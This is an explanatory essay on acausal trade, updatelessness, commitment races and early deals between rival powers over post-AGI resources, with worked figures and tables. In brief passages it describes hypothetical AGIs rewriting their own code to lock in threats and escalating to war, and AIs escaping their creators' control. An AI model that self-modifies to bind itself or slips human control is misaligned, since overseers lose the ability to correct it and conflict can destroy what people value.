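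Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten exact copies, including you, all want simulations of the same person, and that two million other agents share only your taste for consensium and have a link of 0.01 with you. The ratio is 20,010 to 10, or about 2,000. You value self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium, so you do about twice as well by switching to consensium. With 100 copies, the ratio would drop to about 200, and you would do better to buy self-sims.

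Forethought's writers think the ratio could be enormous, perhaps above 10³⁰, but they disagree about how closely private values correlate with ways of deciding, and therefore about the size of the gain. DiGiovanni suspects that agents are linked mainly to those who share their values. That would seriously threaten the gain if your private goal is something other people can also want, such as a particular style of art, but less so if you want simulations of yourself. An agent who reasons exactly as you do but wants simulations of *herself* makes nothing that you value privately, so she increases the numerator of the ratio without increasing the denominator.

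Linear preferences, which made pooling shares worthless, suit moral public goods best. With diminishing returns, acting together never reduced spending on the common good in the cases Forethought checked, but spreading wealth among more people sometimes did. For example, if each person wants exactly one unit of resources for herself before giving anything away, a single owner of 1,000 units gives 999 to the common good, while 100 owners sharing the same total give 900. If people spend a fixed share of their money on the common good whatever it achieves, as many now seem to, acting together doesn't change how much they spend.

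This also weakens one argument for sharing power early. One of Moorhouse's reasons for a deal between the US and China was that it would leave more parties able to trade over their values. Under ECL, even a dictator has distant partners to trade with, so the common good would depend less on how many people share power on Earth.

But people may agree on goals that are not good, such as punishing people excessively or leaving much of space empty as a nature reserve. A nationalist who values her country's benefit a hundred times as much as the world's would rather join a billion compatriots than ten billion people of all nations. And a group with shared goals also has shared fears, which makes it easier to threaten. Forethought doubts that the group would be worse off overall, but threats might be bad for people who care mainly about preventing terrible outcomes.

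### What a later payment cannot repair

An early deal between rival powers could insure each side against losing and also prevent the damage from racing, because neither side would have to race. Suppose racing destroys a fifth of the 10,000 units. If the winner then shares the rest equally, each side has 4,000 units, instead of the 5,000 it would have had under an early deal.

If both sides were certain beforehand that the winner would share, they would have no reason to race. But they would need to be very confident. Suppose China would share if it won, and is deciding whether to race or to step aside and let the US take an undamaged prize. With logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, stepping aside is better only if China is at least 95 percent sure that the US would share. An acausal settlement that nobody foresaw, or that people thought merely likely, would come too late to prevent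 the damage from racing. This is a good reason to follow the advice of the reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* who favoured paying later but still wanted early deals to reduce conflict.

Payment cannot make up for some losses. A winner can spend money preserving a dead rival's religion or language, which is worth something to those who mainly wanted these to survive, but little to those who wanted to live. Payment can also come too late. A share of a galaxy in a hundred years may not help someone who loses her income now.

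People who care only about their own surroundings can receive a payment from an updateless winner in their own branch, and they have a reason to make one if they are updateless themselves. But they gain nothing from trade with other universes. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers only values for which a large enough effect beyond our light cone (the part of the universe we could ever influence) would outweigh everything an action does within it. Many people's values are probably not like that.

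Finally, some winners will reject the argument for acausal trade and share nothing, and an updateless rival that knows this will not share either. But a causal decision theorist facing even odds would still sign an enforceable treaty, because signing it causes the other side to be bound. Enforceable early deals can therefore include parties who would never share for acausal reasons.

The table compares the gains, assuming that the parties are well linked and agree on terms.

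| Gain | What recovering it later requires | Would an early deal secure it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance over shares of a prize | A winner that is updateless or cares about the branches where it lost, and at least one party with diminishing returns within each branch | Yes, if someone can enforce it |
| Insurance over the size of the total | The same, and parties who value resources differently in rich and poor branches; updateless payers if the total is the same everywhere | Yes, although courts may not enforce promises of future windfalls |
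| Bets on mathematical or moral claims | Payers who ignore even what they have proved, or a loser who comes to share the winner's values | Yes, by a wide margin, if the parties can agree on a judge |
| Specialisation between universes | Concern for what exists elsewhere, knowledge of what others value, and terms that leave everyone better off | No, because the parties can never meet |
| Moral public goods | Many more linked agents who share the common goal than who share the private one | On Earth, taxation may do better at any time; it cannot reach other civilisations |
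| Avoiding races, wars and deaths | Great confidence beforehand that the winner will pay | Yes |
| Help for people who care only about their own surroundings | An updateless winner in their own branch | Yes |
| Payments from winners who reject acausal reasoning | Nothing would recover these | Yes, if they sign while uncertain and someone can enforce the deal |

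## What can be decided early in history

Agreeing to a deal early secures many gains better than making concessions later does, but people early in history are badly placed to choose the terms. They know little about their possible counterparts, and may be wrong about what they would want after more thought or about which decision theory is correct. Study would help with all of this, but one side may also learn from it that it is going to win, and may then no longer want to make concessions.

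### Learning enough without learning too much

A small change to the pooling example shows the difficulty. (The figures are illustrative, not published results.) Suppose the richer person can send her 37.5 units as either grain or timber. The poorer person can use only one of these, and neither person knows which. If the sender guesses wrong, she wastes the whole gift. A deal that is sure to fail this way is worth 6.45 in advance, compared with 7.5 for no deal. So A and B should sign a deal that relies on a guess only if the guess has at least a 72 percent chance of being right.

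They could instead study each other first and sign later. But suppose their research would also tell them who is going to be rich.

| What A and B do | Expected utility before they know the state |
|---|---|
| Make no deal | 7.5 |
| Sign now, with a 50 percent chance of guessing right | 7.18 |
| Sign now, with a 90 percent chance of guessing right | 7.76 |
| Study first, without being updateless | 7.5 |
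| Study first, as updateless agents with a perfect link | 7.91 |

If they aren't updateless, they learn from the research how to help each other, but it also removes the richer one's reason to do so. If their guess is 90 percent reliable, they should sign at once when the research has more than a 36 percent chance of revealing who will be rich.

Updateless agents avoid this dilemma because they can use what they learn about grain and timber while still choosing the policy that looked best at even odds. A is still at risk if she only plans to become updateless next year, because she may learn before then that she will be rich, and so may start from odds that already favour her. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* therefore predicts that anyone who works on ECL will have to address either updatelessness or the question of when to stop learning about other civilisations.

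This seems to give an agent a good reason to become updateless as soon as possible, but it would then fix its policy when it knows least. Its rivals have the same reason to hurry.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how its options came about. Kokotajlo argues that such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

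The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. Suppose a driver loses 1 if she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other has already thrown out her wheel. If she throws out her own, she expects to lose 0.5. If she waits, she expects the other to do it first, and she will then lose at least 1. She therefore throws out her wheel, the other driver does the same for the same reason, and they crash.

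An agent moves first, in this sense, if its counterpart learns of its commitment before making one of its own, regardless of which of them acted earlier in time. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining adds to the pressure to commit early, because others may be studying how an agent thinks and responding to what they find. The agent then cannot bluff, and while it keeps thinking, it might learn of someone else's commitment and submit to it. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

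In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think only briefly before modifying themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

In the race between the US and China, the two sides might be fighting over very little. If the favourite has a 90 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution gives it 8,847 of the 10,000 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the underdog 1,511. If each side has committed itself to fighting for the share its preferred rule gives it, their demands exceed the prize by 358 units, less than 4 percent of the total. Accepting the other side's rule would leave the favourite with a utility of 3.93 instead of 3.95, and the underdog with 3.06 instead of 3.18,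 whereas a war that left each side with a single unit would give both a utility of 0.

One objection is that systems clever enough to bind themselves would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit applies before they are clever enough to foresee it. Agents as a group gain from learning about one another first, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AGI could bind itself simply by altering its code, that victims might find it harder to retaliate against, and that it might care less about its reputation. People also do fight, especially where there is no government.

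Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered more than giving AI the right values. After first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

Some routes to later compensation are less exposed to commitment races than others. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL) remarked that these races don't seem to make much sense for ECL alone. This is probably because an ECL participant expects to gain from agents who choose as it does. If it grabs a larger share, that is evidence that they are grabbing larger shares too. The race starts when agents predict one another and adapt to those predictions.

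### Whether better reasoners would avoid the race

Some people think advanced agents could solve the problem technically. One argument is that an agent doesn't need to hurry, because it must commit before it looks at the other side's commitment but can think for as long as it likes before looking. It should also choose penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement, so that a small clash does little damage.

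Suppose two agents each claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The extra penalty discourages greed, because without it an agent could claim 70 percent in the hope of meeting someone who claimed only 30, and would lose nothing if it was wrong.

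Under this rule, the US and China would destroy about 1,074 units in a dispute over 358, leaving the favourite with 8,131 units and the underdog with 795. This is wasteful, but much better than a war that destroys nearly everything.

The claim that nobody has to hurry may have a fatal flaw, which its proposer later noticed. To choose a sensible commitment, an agent has to think about whom it might meet. If it happens to imagine a counterpart accurately enough, it has in effect already looked at that counterpart, which can then threaten it. The proportionate penalties would still be useful even then, because they limit the damage when commitments clash.

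An agent could also leave itself room to correct mistakes. It might resolve never to give in to bullies, but make an exception if it discovers a reasonable idea of fairness it had overlooked, and offer compensation if it has already punished someone unjustly. This would probably save Kokotajlo's two AGIs, if they could still use the exception when they met. But a counterpart might make an offer that expires before the agent has time to reconsider. In acausal trade, the counterpart might simulate only the first hundred steps of the agent's reasoning and miss a change of mind at step 101.

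Agents in contact could also agree on a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of it, each could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others did. This could work between governments, but distant civilisations have no shared clock and no way to announce that they are withdrawing.

All of these proposals depend on someone adopting them in time. An AI could be excellent at science and engineering without having thought about commitment races, and the people who build it might fix its commitments before it does. More intelligence also doesn't obviously lead to agreement on what is fair. The two AGIs in the example could state both bargaining solutions precisely, but neither had a plan for meeting someone who preferred the solution it didn't.

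### Staying open to new possibilities

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin try to reduce the harm from committing too early. They consider agents that have never thought of some possibility, such as a board-game player who doesn't know a certain rule exists. An agent might commit itself before it has thought of a view of fairness that its counterpart turns out to hold.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what odds it should have started with if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those odds, as far as its past actions still allow.

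Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. With the same payoffs as before, Alice does best if she is disposed to dare whatever happens, because the predictor foresees this and swerves. But some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless, and Alice doesn't think of this possibility until she sees a predictor dare.

| | Closed-minded Alice, who always dares | Open-minded Alice, who swerves once she thinks of crazy predictors |
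|---|---|---|
| Normal predictor | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy predictor | −10 | −1 |

If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of *p*, always daring is worth −10*p* and being ready to swerve is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 0.1. If she had no reason to think either kind of predictor more likely and gave each a probability of 0.5, always daring would be worth −5 on average.

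The drawback is in the top row, where a normal predictor can foresee that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, so it dares to make sure she thinks of them. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both best by the agent's revised odds and safe from this sort of manipulation. They prefer the rule that is best by the revised odds, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

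A reader objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. Macé and colleagues answered that it gives up no expected value by the odds it now thinks it should have started with. This is right, but much depends on what those odds are. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a later post on updateless decision theory, describes a case in which Omega comes back a week after the counterfactual mugging and asks for more money because of the same coin toss. By the original odds, the second payment looks as good as the first. If Omega came every week for a year and asked for $100 each time, someone who kept to those odds would pay $5,200 over a single toss. At some point she would naturally wonder whether they were the right odds to keep.

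One of the original proposers said in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an open-minded agent could revise its starting odds either by becoming aware of new possibilities or by thinking harder about how one should set such odds.

Further reflection could undermine the insurance. Suppose A is rich and updateless, and originally gave each state an even chance. She then decides that she should have given herself a 75 percent chance of being rich. B's branch now has a third as much weight as her own, which is below the one half at which she starts to give, so she keeps everything. Any revised chance above two thirds has the same effect. She might be right about the odds, but 37.5 units also depend on her answer, and B would have foreseen that. To keep the insurance intact, A should accept only revisions she would also have accepted if she had turned out poor.

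With that restriction, open-minded updatelessness is a promising response to the early reasoner's dilemma. People could rule out the excuse that they have won without first imagining every kind of counterpart. But much of it is unfinished. Macé and colleagues leave open how it should handle logical uncertainty, and whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its beliefs. They also note that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily. That would bring back some of the pressure to commit early.

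### Norms in place of particular trades

Andrew Critch thinks people have paid too much attention to trades between particular pairs of civilisations. He thinks a civilisation could do better by working out what many others would value or tolerate, since all of them might then reward it at once. Critch expects the result to resemble ordinary morality more than a series of exotic bargains, and calls it *acausal normalcy*.

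Critch considers norms about respecting boundaries the most likely. For example, an alien civilisation should get our consent before visiting Earth, just as a visitor should get your consent before entering your home. Critch compares the search for such norms to what moral philosophers already do. This search may not be urgent, because almost everyone would prefer norms that civilisations have enough time to discover.

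Wei Dai asked why the outcome would be a set of norms, when civilisations might instead work out their values and merge them into one utility function. Dai also pointed out that many of the agents could be AIs whose creators had lost control of them, which makes their preferences harder to guess. Critch answered that merging also requires norms. For example, civilisations would have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply their gains, and how to deal with any that had exaggerated their preferences to get more out of the merger.

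Shared norms would be much less demanding for early reasoners than detailed trades, since nobody would need to know what any particular partner wants. A norm against punishing honest disagreement about fairness might also prevent some wars. But norms about boundaries mostly restrict what agents do to one another, whereas insurance requires a winner to give something away. A can respect B's boundaries and still keep all 100 units. A norm of compensating the unlucky would be more useful to B, though it would again raise the questions of how much to give and from whose starting point. Critch also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

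### How urgent any of this is

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that people may need to act soon to make future AI systems practise ECL, because they could lose control of AI, or whoever ends up controlling it might not want it to consider ECL. Even an AI with good values might make serious mistakes when it first thinks about such unfamiliar matters. The argument is weaker if later thinkers will all converge on the same view of decision theory whatever people do now.

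The piece also suggests that agents may have to make some commitments early because their acausal influence could shrink over time. In a comment, one of its writers worried that an AI might do something that weakens its correlation with other agents before it discovers ECL, so people might want to warn it early. The writer added that the loss might be negligible, or that correlation and updatelessness might not work like that, in which case there would be no rush.

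The writer was similarly unsure about civilisations that fail to control their AI. Perhaps people have to commit to helping such civilisations now, before knowing whether they will control their own AI. Or perhaps an updateless successor would see that helping had been the right policy and would help anyway. As with Greenblatt's planets, the answer depends on whether that successor would set aside the knowledge that its makers succeeded.

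Another commenter preferred to make AI philosophically competent and let it solve decision theory before making such important decisions. This avoids building in a mistaken theory, but it would fail if the AI first learned the wrong things, such as which side had won, and then settled on a theory that gave weight to them. Early work on ECL may also compete with work on making AI safe. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports a rough guess by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that having all the answers relevant to ECL would be worth 5 to 10 percent as much as having all the answers relevant to AI alignment. He later thought that some of the numbers behind this guess were too low. DiGiovanni would presumably give a lower estimate.

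How urgently we need to sign ordinary deals depends on how confident we should be that acausal trade works. Tom Davidson, in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, suggests that an acausal trader would want to simulate our period in particular, because civilisation is about to become able to lock in deals. One reply was that nobody can be very confident that acausal trade happens, since every formal decision theory has serious flaws. Whoever runs the simulations might also reject such trade, want nothing that we have, or find that arranging it takes too many resources.

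A defender answered that we can know murder is wrong without solving ethics. Several plausible decision theories seem to support acausal trade, and even a causal decision theorist can trade through simulations. The critic was not persuaded, because people are bad at surveying all the plausible answers to a philosophical question. For example, nobody in the first half century of decision theory thought updatelessness might be worth investigating.

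The two also disagreed about free-riding. There are too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders would have to study a sample and rely on statistics. A civilisation might then hope to benefit without contributing, and if enough tried this, trade could collapse. The defender replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Traders could reward only the simulated civilisations they saw rewarding others. This might sustain cooperation once established, but the defender was not sure that civilisations could establish it.

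Even someone who is fairly convinced that acausal trade works should want an early deal. Suppose the US and China are equally likely to win their race, and an enforceable treaty would give each of them 5,000 units. Without the treaty, if each side is 90 percent sure that the winner will share equally anyway, its prospects are worth as much to it as a guaranteed 3,381 units. At 50 percent confidence, they are worth only 707.

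### Three ways to word an early deal

The most direct approach is to settle the details now, for example in a treaty that gives each power half of the prize. If acausal trade fails, the treaty protects the loser as far as it can be enforced. If acausal trade works, the treaty may bind both sides to terms that wiser successors would have improved, or prevent them from using the resources in a better bargain with other civilisations. The guardrails that Moorhouse proposes would rule out some bad terms, but not those that look sensible to everyone at the time.

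In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Cotton-Barratt suggested specifying only general principles of exchange and trusting smarter and wiser successors to interpret them fairly. He suspected that truly wise deals would look quite different from any that Moorhouse describes. OscarD's proposal for a joint superintelligence includes a version of this idea, in which the US and China might agree on a process of moral reflection and let the system follow it wherever it led. Each side presumably believes that a sound process would vindicate its own outlook, so each would expect to do well and be more willing to sign.

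If acausal trade works, the parties lose little by agreeing on general principles, because their successors would have looked for fair terms anyway. If it fails, the outcome depends heavily on who interprets those principles. In a race where the favourite has a 90 percent chance of winning, a "fair" share for the underdog could be 5,000 units or 1,153, depending on the starting point, and the favourite would prefer the smaller figure if it won. The principles therefore protect the loser only if the deal also names an interpreter whom the winner cannot replace.

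The reader who answered Moorhouse with "Skill issue?" would accept specific terms now, provided the parties agreed to drop them if later reasoning supported a better settlement. This seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, because the terms remain in force if acausal trade fails. But a winner would have a strong incentive to claim that later reasoning supports a settlement in the winner's favour.

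| Early deal | Loss if acausal trade works | Loss if acausal trade fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed terms | Improvements that wiser successors would have found, and better uses of the resources elsewhere | The cost of any bad terms or weak enforcement |
| General principles | Little, if the successors reason well | Most of the insurance, if the winner controls the interpretation |
| Detailed terms that give way | Little, unless the parties dispute whether a better settlement exists | Nothing if nobody misuses the clause; all of the insurance if the winner does |

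A rough calculation, again illustrative, shows how strict the clause would have to be. At even odds, the equal treaty is worth a utility of 3.70 to each side. Suppose a better settlement would give both sides twice as many units, which would add 0.30. If the winner instead uses the clause as an excuse to keep everything, each side's expected utility falls to 2, a loss of 1.70. So the clause is worth including only if a genuine improvement is nearly six times as likely as an abuse.

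Suppose a guaranteed minimum ensures that the clause can't reduce the loser's share below 1,000 units. The loss from an abuse is then only 0.22, and the clause is worthwhile even if a genuine improvement is only three quarters as likely as an abuse. The powers could fix that minimum in detail now, since it takes little wisdom to know that they don't want to end up with nothing. They could leave the other 8,000 units to general principles or to a clause that gives way, with a judge they had chosen before either knew who would win.
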